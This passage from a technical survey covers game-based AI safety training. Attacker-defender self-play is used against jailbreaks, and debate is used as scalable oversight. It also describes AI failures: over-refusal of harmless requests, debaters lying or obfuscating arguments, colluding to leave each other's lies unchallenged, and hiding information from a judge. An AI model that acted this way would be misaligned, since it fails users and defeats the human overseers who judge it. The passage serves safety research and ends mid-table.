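A defender that faces only harmful prompts can win by refusing everything, and Theorem 1 allows this because such a model is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore drew half of their 26,000 seeds from benign requests. They gave half of each kind to the attacker to rewrite and sent the rest to the defender unchanged.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on plain benign requests is not enough to keep a model from refusing harmless ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on plain harmful and benign requests without an attacker. The model still answered ordinary benign requests, but its compliance with benign requests that looked like attacks fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. With the full game, compliance with these lookalikes was 96.8%, because the defender had learned from the attacker's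 disguised benign prompts to tell a suspicious style from a harmful request.

The payoff still lets the defender play safe by giving vague replies. Suppose the defender assigns probability q to a prompt being harmful. According to the table, a refusal earns 0.5 + q on average, while a vague but harmless reply earns 1.5 − q. A full answer, which does harm if the prompt is harmful, earns 1.5 − 3q. The full answer never beats the vague one, because the classifier checks for harm and refusal but not for helpfulness. Something outside this payoff has to keep the replies useful. Self-RedTeam relies on a KL penalty, which penalises the model during training for moving its outputs away from those of the original model, and on optional fine-tuning with ordinary conversations.

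### Format and faithfulness as constraints

Self-RedTeam also rewards both roles for following the required format, and rewards the attacker for preserving the seed's intent. Without this faithfulness reward, the attacker could turn every seed into whichever kind of prompt the defender handled worse, and the defender would no longer see a balanced mix.

These rewards do not cancel, so the complete payoff is not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the rewards as constraints. They define sets of permitted attackers and permitted defenders, and the remaining payoff between permitted players is zero-sum. Training cannot force a neural network to stay inside such a set, so it uses penalties instead. If the penalties are large enough, the solution should lie close to an equilibrium of the constrained game.

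This view is reasonable, because a player that always satisfies a constraint gets the same reward for it every time, and adding a constant to the payoff does not affect strategy. However, the proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over as directly as Liu and colleagues say. It compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, but they permit only defenders that do not refuse benign prompts. The proof also relies on an attacker that sends the same prompt whatever the seed, which faithfulness rules out.

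The argument can be repaired by applying it to one seed at a time and comparing with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones harmlessly. This requires every benign prompt to have a harmless answer. The repaired theorem covers only prompts that are faithful rewrites of some seed, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of harm that the seeds don't include.

A designer should also log how often the players break the constraints. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%. The attacker's success rate stayed high, partly because the attacker was often no longer doing the task.

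### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five small open models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a copy of the Llama model without its safety training. They compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts. Some runs added supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to ordinary requests.

The table gives their results for the 14B Qwen model. The first two columns show how often it replied harmfully to disguised harmful prompts from two test sets. The last column shows how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a correction for answer length.

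| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Compliance with benign lookalikes | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender-only with fine-tuning | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
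| Self-play with fine-tuning | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play with fine-tuning roughly halved the rate of harmful replies in both test sets and maintained conversational quality. The model was even safer when self-play was used without fine-tuning, but the share of its answers preferred to GPT-4o's fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

This loss seems more likely to have come from reinforcement learning on a reasoning format that was new to the model than from the game itself. Defender-only training caused almost as much loss, while self-play without private reasoning caused none. But removing the private reasoning is not a general fix, because Llama trained that way complied with only 52.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.4%.

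Self-play's advantage over defender-only training was smaller for the 7B Qwen model. When both methods included fine-tuning, 17.9% of replies on WildGuardTest were harmful after self-play, compared with 20.2% after defender-only training. On the disguised prompts of HarmBench, another test set, defender-only training did slightly better, with 15.9% harmful replies compared with 16.1%. Self-play without fine-tuning took about 45% longer than defender-only training because the model had to write the attacks.

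Training against a changing defender made the attacker's tactics more varied. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8%.

WildGuard supplied the training reward and also scored several of the tests, so the model might only have learned to write replies that WildGuard scores well. But the improvement on WildGuardTest is real, because two other groups also found it when they tested the released 7B model with different judges. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and found that harmful replies fell from 38.6% to 22.0%. Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard and found a drop from 36.5% to 25.5%.

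On DAN, a collection of attacks found in the wild, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but two other groups did not find a similar fall. Paulus and colleagues found no change from 36.3%, and Wen and colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after.

MAGIC produced larger reductions on fixed prompts. Harmful replies on WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3% for the 7B Qwen model and from 22.8% to 0.9% for the 14B one. The reduction came with lower quality in the 14B model, whose preference rate dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%.

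For the 7B model, training against a fixed attacker gave even fewer harmful replies (1.2%). But that model complied with only 81.2% of benign requests that sounded unsafe, compared with 94.5% after the full game. Here, the adapting attacker helped mainly by keeping the defender from refusing too many benign requests.

Adaptive attacks, which search for prompts that work on a particular model, still often succeed. On the 14B Self-RedTeam model, PAIR, an attack that refines its prompts over several attempts, succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%. That defender had trained on single prompts, so its training game did not include multi-turn attacks. For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues extended the game to several turns by instructing the attacker to take the defender's earlier replies into account,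 but the success rate of a multi-turn attack on the 7B model fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

The attacker trained alongside a defender is also a poor test of that defender. MAGIC's attacker succeeded against the original 7B model 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. A fair test therefore needs a fresh attacker trained against the finished defender.

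### The case against a zero-sum payoff

Paulus and colleagues argue that this kind of game should not be zero-sum. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by steering the user towards safe, related information. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. They think this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training would not come close to the equilibrium and the defender would not become robust.

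The judge scores the two players on opposite criteria, which swap depending on whether the seed is harmful or benign. On a harmful seed, it rates the defender on deflection and the attacker on the reply's compliance. On a benign seed, it rates the defender on compliance and the attacker on deflection. Gibberish scores badly on both criteria, so neither player benefits from it. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that preserves it.

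The objection applies to some extent to any zero-sum design, because the attacker must gain any points the defender loses for gibberish, but the designer can choose how many. Suppose the judge scores deflection and compliance from 0 to 10, and on a harmful seed the defender receives the deflection score minus the compliance score. The attacker then receives 10 for full compliance, 0 for gibberish and −10 for full deflection. It still scores higher for gibberish than for a deflection, but a genuine failure earns it more than either.

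The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a reversed version of AdvGame's own judge. A classifier that checks only for harm and refusal would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. Under the table of scores, the defender would then get 0.5 for gibberish on a harmful prompt and the full score on a benign one. So on benign prompts, the attacker has no incentive to cause gibberish and the defender has none to avoid it.

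Swapping the criteria also has a drawback, because it gives the players a shared interest and so lets both gain at once. They are meant to share an interest in readable replies, but they may find others. If half the replies comply fully and half deflect fully, each player averages 5 out of 10. Both would do better with replies that scored 6 on each scale, and a reply that gives part of the harmful content in cautious language might score that.

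AdvGame still has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose any probabilities, because a KL penalty applies to both. Under this penalty, the best defender gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β), where R is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Every reply that was possible before training therefore stays possible. Paulus and colleagues use a β of 0.1, so if a harmful reply's reward is 1 point lower than a safe reply's, training divides the ratio of the harmful reply's probability to the safe one's by about 22,000. A KL penalty has the same effect in a zero-sum game, so the strict guarantee that harm never happens holds only without the penalty.

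### Should one model play both roles?

AdvGame and MAGIC both use separate models for the attacker and the defender. Wen and colleagues argue that training one model for both roles pulls its weights in conflicting directions, because the objectives are opposite. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to do so is unsafe as a defender. Anyone who receives a Self-RedTeam defender also receives its attacker, because the two share weights, while a developer who trains separate models can release the defender without the attacker.

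Liu and colleagues used a single model for both roles mainly to save memory, and also to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots. They found that the two roles interfered with each other. They had to normalise the rewards separately for each role to get good performance, and Llama refused to write an attack in 25.3% of sampled cases. The payoff does not explain these refusals, since an attacker that refuses loses the game. The defender's caution had apparently carried over to the attacker.

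But the refusals depend heavily on the starting model. With the same shared design, the Qwen models refused in about 0.1% of cases. Using separate weights does not remove the problem either. Paulus and colleagues had to start their Llama attacker from a copy without safety training, and Wen and colleagues had to fine-tune theirs on examples of rewritten prompts first.

### What the comparison with Self-RedTeam isolates

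Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on the 7B Qwen model and also tested several variants of AdvGame. The table shows how often each model replied harmfully to disguised harmful prompts. The full version of AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways besides payoff and weights, including that AdvGame's judge compares two replies instead of scoring one at a time, and that AdvGame generates training text from a running average of recent weights.

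| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, full version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

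The full version does far better than Self-RedTeam here. PAIR attacks also succeeded against it much less often, 7.2% of the time compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. Results on Llama are more mixed. AdvGame gave more harmful replies than Self-RedTeam on DAN (42.0% against 32.3%) and complied with slightly fewer harmless requests that look harmful (69.9% against 72.8%).

These results do not show that the non-zero-sum payoff is responsible. The version without averaging keeps the swapped criteria and the separate weights, yet does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The closest match to Self-RedTeam is the version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a numerical score for each reply. It beats Self-RedTeam on all three test sets, but it changes both the payoff and the weights, and uses a different, larger judge. AdvGame also had more computing power, with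 up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four processors of the same type.

MAGIC, a third case for comparison, uses separate weights for the attacker and defender but keeps the zero-sum payoff, apart from a format reward for the attacker. Its harmful reply rate on WildGuardTest was 2.3%, close to AdvGame's 1.2%, though the two groups used different judges. AdvGame did better against PAIR, which succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC, but the groups also set up that attack differently.

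Testing whether the payoff matters would require training AdvGame twice, once with the swapped criteria and once with the attacker's preferences reversed, with everything else the same. Until someone runs this comparison, the experiments give a designer little reason to give up the guarantees of a zero-sum payoff. The gibberish argument is still a good reason to track how often the defender's replies become unreadable during training.

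## Setting the payoff for two debaters before a judge

A classifier can score an attacker and a defender because harmful text is fairly easy to recognise. For some questions, such as whether a thousand-page proof is correct, nobody can score an answer just by reading it. Debate is a game for such questions, because a judge who cannot check an answer may still be able to tell which of two debaters is winning an argument about it.

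### The 2018 protocol

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, so each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

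After training, the system can stop at step 2 and simply give its answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every point for and against each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

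The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, when one debater lies, the other will usually refute the lie and win, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim about lying as an empirical one that depends on the judge and the questions.

### What an opponent adds

To see how much debate could extend what a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in P. If a single debater gives it proofs to check, it can decide the problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. A sudoku solution, for example, is hard to find but easy to check.

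With two opposing debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. PSPACE contains NP and, most researchers believe, much more. It includes finding perfect play in any board game with a polynomial limit on its length.

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is whether there are exactly seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says yes. She must say how many of her seven primes fall in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

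| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. A false total always leaves at least one false half, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no winning move. The judge does four additions and one test instead of 16 tests. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the judge would need 100 additions and one test instead of about 10³⁰ tests.

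The question is whether there is a split such that, whichever half Bob picks, there is a further split such that, whichever half he picks next, and so on, the last number passes the test. The result holds for all of PSPACE because every problem in that class can be written in this nested form, with Alice choosing at each "there is" and Bob at each "whichever".

The judge does not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

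The 2018 theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, which is not possible when the judge is human. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may lose to a dishonest opponent because finding the flaw in a lie would take too long. Buhl and colleagues therefore require honesty to be the equilibrium even for debaters with realistic limits.

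### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from six random bright pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time.

One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. After declaring their digits, they took turns revealing bright pixels, three each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The players chose each move with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations and had full access to the judge; they were not trained models. The honest player won on 88.9% of pictures, even though the liar could try all nine false digits on each picture and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels,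 accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Much of this gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. In a version without declared digits, the judge chose among all ten, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures compare more fairly with the judge's unaided scores, because the judge's task is the same. The experiment supports the idea that strong play favours the truth before a fixed judge, but it did not test whether training produces such play.

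### When the truth is the equilibrium

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked which answers the equilibrium favours. They divided a debate into an answering phase and an argument phase. Once both debaters have answered, the argument phase is a zero-sum game whose value ideal debaters can work out in advance. The answering phase can therefore be written as a payoff table, with a row for each of one debater's possible answers, a column for each of the other's, and the value of the resulting argument in each cell.

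The feature debate is a simple model of debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the right answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer and makes N arguments, each of which truthfully reveals one fact. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them on the revealed facts, and estimates the right answer. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that estimate.

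If N is at least the number of facts that matter, the debate is "truth-promoting", meaning that every equilibrium answer is correct. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone, so neither can keep the judge from the truth. With one argument fewer than that, an equilibrium answer can be wrong.

One of their examples is a question whose answer is yes only if several facts all hold. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all three of its bolts are sound, and the judge gives each bolt an independent 50% chance. All three are in fact sound, so the right answer is 1. Each debater can reveal two facts. The one who wants a high estimate reveals two bolts, while the other reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. The third bolt remains unknown, so the judge's estimate is ½, which gives these payoffs:

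| Payoff to the first debater | Opponent answers 0 | Opponent answers ½ | Opponent answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Answers ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Answers 1 | 0 | −½ | 0 |

Both debaters should answer ½, and a debater who tells the truth loses to one who hedges. If each debater could make only one argument, the estimate would be ¼. If the rules also allowed only the answers 0 and 1, the false answer would beat the true one.

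The debater defending the truth loses here because the judge ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent, who can see every bolt, has not shown a cracked one, even though a single cracked bolt would settle the matter. In the 2018 protocol, a debater could claim that all three bolts are sound, and the judge would accept this unless the opponent pointed to a cracked one. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims are probably critical to debate's success. But they require the judge to trust unchallenged claims, which is unwise early in training, when the opponent may be too weak to challenge them.

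Other feature debates fail in different ways. If the question is whether the number of sound bolts is odd, the judge's estimate stays at ½ as long as one bolt is unseen. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that takes several arguments to explain away, until the honest debater has no arguments left.

Independent pieces of evidence are easier to analyse, because each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount and each debater uses its strongest pieces first. The equilibrium answer is then unique, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start even, ten facts each double the odds of "yes", and two facts each divide them by eight. All the evidence gives odds of 1,024 to 64, or a 94% chance of "yes". If each debater has only two arguments, the odds are 4 to 64 and the equilibrium answer is 6%. With ten arguments each, the judge would see all the evidence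 and reach the 94% answer.

A different rule for picking the winner might help with such cases. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) treats this rule as the main design problem. In one example, a politician hears from two biased economists about the minimum wage and sets up a game that shows roughly how many supporting examples each has.

A debate can also bring the judge close to the truth without revealing everything, if a few facts largely determine the answer. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most ½, the second by at most ¼, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. By Kovařík and Carey's method, a debater with 21 arguments can keep the judge's estimate within 1/16 of the truth.

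They also suggest measuring how much the result depends on who speaks last, a test that does not require knowing the right answer. In a feature debate, the judge's estimate can end at one of two values, depending on which side speaks last, and every answer between them is an equilibrium answer. If the two values are 0.4 apart, at least one equilibrium answer is wrong by 0.2 or more.

The digit results fit this pattern. With four pixels and no declared digits, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Declaring the digits raised accuracy and cut that gap from 17.4 points to 2.9. But a small gap does not prove accuracy. In the bridge example, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the equilibrium answer is still wrong by ½.

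### The judge's errors become part of the target

In all these games, the equilibrium answer is the one that fares best before the particular judge. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game makes only one mistake among the 16 numbers, believing that 15 is prime. Alice then wins by claiming seven primes. If she truthfully claims six, Bob's optimal play is to lead the dispute down to 15, where the judge rules against her.

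The digit judge had a weakness of this kind, with successful lies concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. A debater trained with this judge would learn to answer 8 too often. Designers can look for such errors by running debates on questions with known answers and checking whether the winning lies share a pattern.

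Human judges make systematic errors too. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment, people who read AI-written arguments for both sides got 73% of questions right, while the model alone got 75%. This is weak evidence about debate at equilibrium, because each side made only one argument and the model had no debate training. But it suggests that hearing both sides is not enough to correct a judge who is inclined to trust the AI.

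*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for when the judge makes few errors but nobody knows which answers are wrong. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her claim has an argument that still holds if that fraction of the answers is wrong.

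Suppose Bob can overwrite the judge's answer about one of the 16 numbers. Alice can no longer win by claiming seven primes, because Bob can correct the mistake about 15. She still cannot win by claiming six, because he can leave the mistake alone. She can win with the vaguer but true claim that there are six to eight.

The designer must still decide which set of questions the fraction refers to. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask might be wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters steer towards. A commenter also worried that Bob could overwrite just the few answers that matter to the debate, which would make many true claims impossible to defend. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise the fraction until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little.

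Debaters have some freedom even when the judge always reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater with several winning arguments can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. In their model, a debater passes on unrelated information by reporting probabilities that are slightly off, but not by enough to lose. The information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the payoff does not discourage this.

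### Wins, graded scores and admissions of ignorance

A debater who is losing has a reason to gamble if only the verdict counts. Suppose the judge's score runs from −1 to 1, a positive score wins, and a debater is heading for −0.4. A misleading argument would give it a 30% chance of finishing at 0.1 and otherwise leave it at −0.9. This raises its chance of winning from zero to 30% but lowers its average score to −0.6. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding one debater with the score itself and the other with the negative of that score, which discourages such gambles. But the judge then has to provide a meaningful number instead of just picking a winner.

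The judge's instructions also affect the payoff. Irving and colleagues recommend rewarding debaters who admit ignorance and successfully defend that answer, so that they need not guess when a question is too hard. If ignorance is too easy to defend, debaters will plead it about everything, which a designer would soon notice. Debaters who fail to admit ignorance when they should are harder to notice.

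### Scoring each statement separately

Some researchers have questioned whether debaters should compete at all. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models debaters who want only to persuade and can send any message without penalty. The model has an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth, so the judge does no better than without debate. This is a serious problem when the judge cannot check anything. The digit and prime-counting games avoid it because players cannot fake a pixel and the judge tests the final number.

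In the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed scoring that is not zero-sum. The judge assesses each statement as soon as a debater makes it. A debater who makes an apparently decisive objection to the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. For example, one AI system suggests spending a found $100 on a kitten, and the other objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets. If the objection convinces the judge, the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first might then recover a point by replying that a friend would take the kitten.

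The unequal amounts are meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose it could instead tell a lie that convinces the judge for now, and the opponent will refute that lie with probability r. If a refutation took away 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − r on average, which is never worse than conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2r on average, which is worse than conceding if the opponent refutes more than half of such lies.

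Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the same penalty also discourages honest objections. A debater who exposes a lie gains 1 point but risks losing 2 if the liar has a convincing comeback. If the chance of such a comeback is above one half, the honest debater does better by conceding, so the lie goes unchallenged.

Shah also argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument, true or false, has a reply that would convince the judge, because nothing in the game would then distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. But if honest arguments eventually leave the opponent without a convincing reply, a long enough zero-sum debate already favours honesty, because the honest side gets the last word. Demski accepted that the post gave little reason to prefer scoring that is not zero-sum. Demski still thought that convincing lies might exist but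 be harder to find than the truth, which would be an argument about what training finds rather than about the equilibrium.

One possible advantage of Demski's scoring is that the designer can penalise both debaters for lying. In a zero-sum debate where the debaters answer in turn, if the first gives the best answer, the second may need a plausible lie to have any chance of winning. Penalising lies detected inside the model could then stop the second debater from learning to play. With Demski's scoring, the second debater can concede instead of lying.

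The scoring also gives the debaters a shared interest of the kind that *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns against, because every successful objection lowers their combined score by 1. Collusion would be hard to detect, because two debaters that had learned to leave each other's lies alone would concede at once, just as two honest debaters would. Both pairs would produce short debates with a combined score of zero.

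## Prover–estimator debate and the cost of refuting a false argument

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always refute a false total because he can count the primes himself and see which half is wrong. But a debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after people in their debate experiments learned to exploit it.

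### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

Suppose the debaters are asked whether a number with several hundred digits is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test, a fast check for primality, that a factor exists, but no known algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alice can exploit this gap. She says the number is prime, splits the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges, for example, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the four claims is false but not which. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it again. After three rounds, the chance that the disputed range still contains the factor is 1 in 64, and by the time the range is a single number, the chance is close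 to zero.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. For all of these, people could build dishonest arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. The method is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. A debater who does this many times usually ends up with false assumptions from which the wrong answer follows easily. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

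An honest opponent can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. In two honest arguments that had grown to about 30 claims each, the debaters' largest disagreement on any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

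Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if the argument failed. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1,000 of the steps are wrong, 100 checks will almost certainly find a wrong step whenever it fails. So the argument has to be short or robust, and they believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

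### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid the problem is to stop splitting claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out her complete argument in steps that a human could judge, and Bob looks for a false step. Because every step is simple, Bob can find the flaw by checking them all, and the human judges only the step he disputes. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to do the task alone. The number of human judgements also stays fixed however long the argument is, so a rater could give feedback on a whole legal contract after reading a few sentences.

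The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that a debater has to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving's team give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, the model defends only the part its opponent attacks, but in a doubly-efficient debate it must explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version of an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

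### Making the prover find the error

Prover–estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, so if neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, Bob wins.

The rules depend on the number of rounds, d, and on a number ρ that measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors.

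1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability picks an answer, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, which settles whether the current claim counts as true.
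4. If Alice said "too low", she receives a stake times the difference between this result (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over. The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round.
6. At the end, a human judges a basic claim, and the human's verdict replaces the random draw. The stake is now 1.

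The game is zero-sum. Alice has to state the basic facts behind her argument without seeing the debate so far, so she can't change them to suit the disputed branch.

In the primality example, Bob gives "prime" a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. When she splits the range into four parts, he says that exactly one contains the factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each part then has a 75% chance of being free of factors, while the chance that all four are free is still 0. If Alice picks a part and says that 75% is too low, she is right three times out of four. At a stake of 1, she gains 0.25 when she is right and loses 0.75 when she is wrong, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can continue in the same way, giving each part a probability of 15/16 in the next round and 63/64 in the one after.

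### Provability and stability

Alice must also be able to win when she is truthful, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two conditions for this. The first is that the argument is provable, meaning that a single strategy available to the prover correctly answers the main question, every subclaim and the basic facts they rest on.

The second condition is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. This must hold for every joint distribution over the subclaims that meets the ε limit, for every ε, and at every point the debate might reach. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

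Suppose twelve studies have tested a drug, eight of them found that it works, and the claim is that more than half did. The claim fails if two of the eight are mistaken. Bob can say that exactly two are mistaken, with every pair equally likely. His error on each of the eight is then only 1/4, but he is completely wrong about the claim, so the stability ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4, because if each of the eight is mistaken with probability ε, the expected number of mistakes is 8ε, and the chance of two or more is at most half of that, or 4ε.

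If ten of the twelve studies agreed, four would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, and ρ would fall to 2.5. If the claim needed all twelve subclaims to be true, one false subclaim would be enough to make it false, and ρ would be 12.

The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. This led to an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is true taken alone. Alice disputes one subclaim at a time, so the game tests only marginal probabilities, and Bob can keep each one close to the truth while making the errors coincide. If each of the eight studies has a 1% chance of being mistaken, independent mistakes overturn the majority about 0.3% of the time, while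 mistakes that always come in pairs overturn it 4% of the time. The corrected definition accounts for such linked mistakes.

### Why the stakes rise

Because the stakes rise, Bob loses if he lies about a true and stable argument. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three rounds, and the correct answer is yes. Alice says yes, but Bob gives it a probability of 0, so she loses the opening reward of 1/256. In each round he can hide his error by spreading it over the subclaims, but because the argument is stable, he can't shrink the error by more than a factor of four.

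| Stage | Stake | Bob's error on the current claim | Smallest subclaim error that hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
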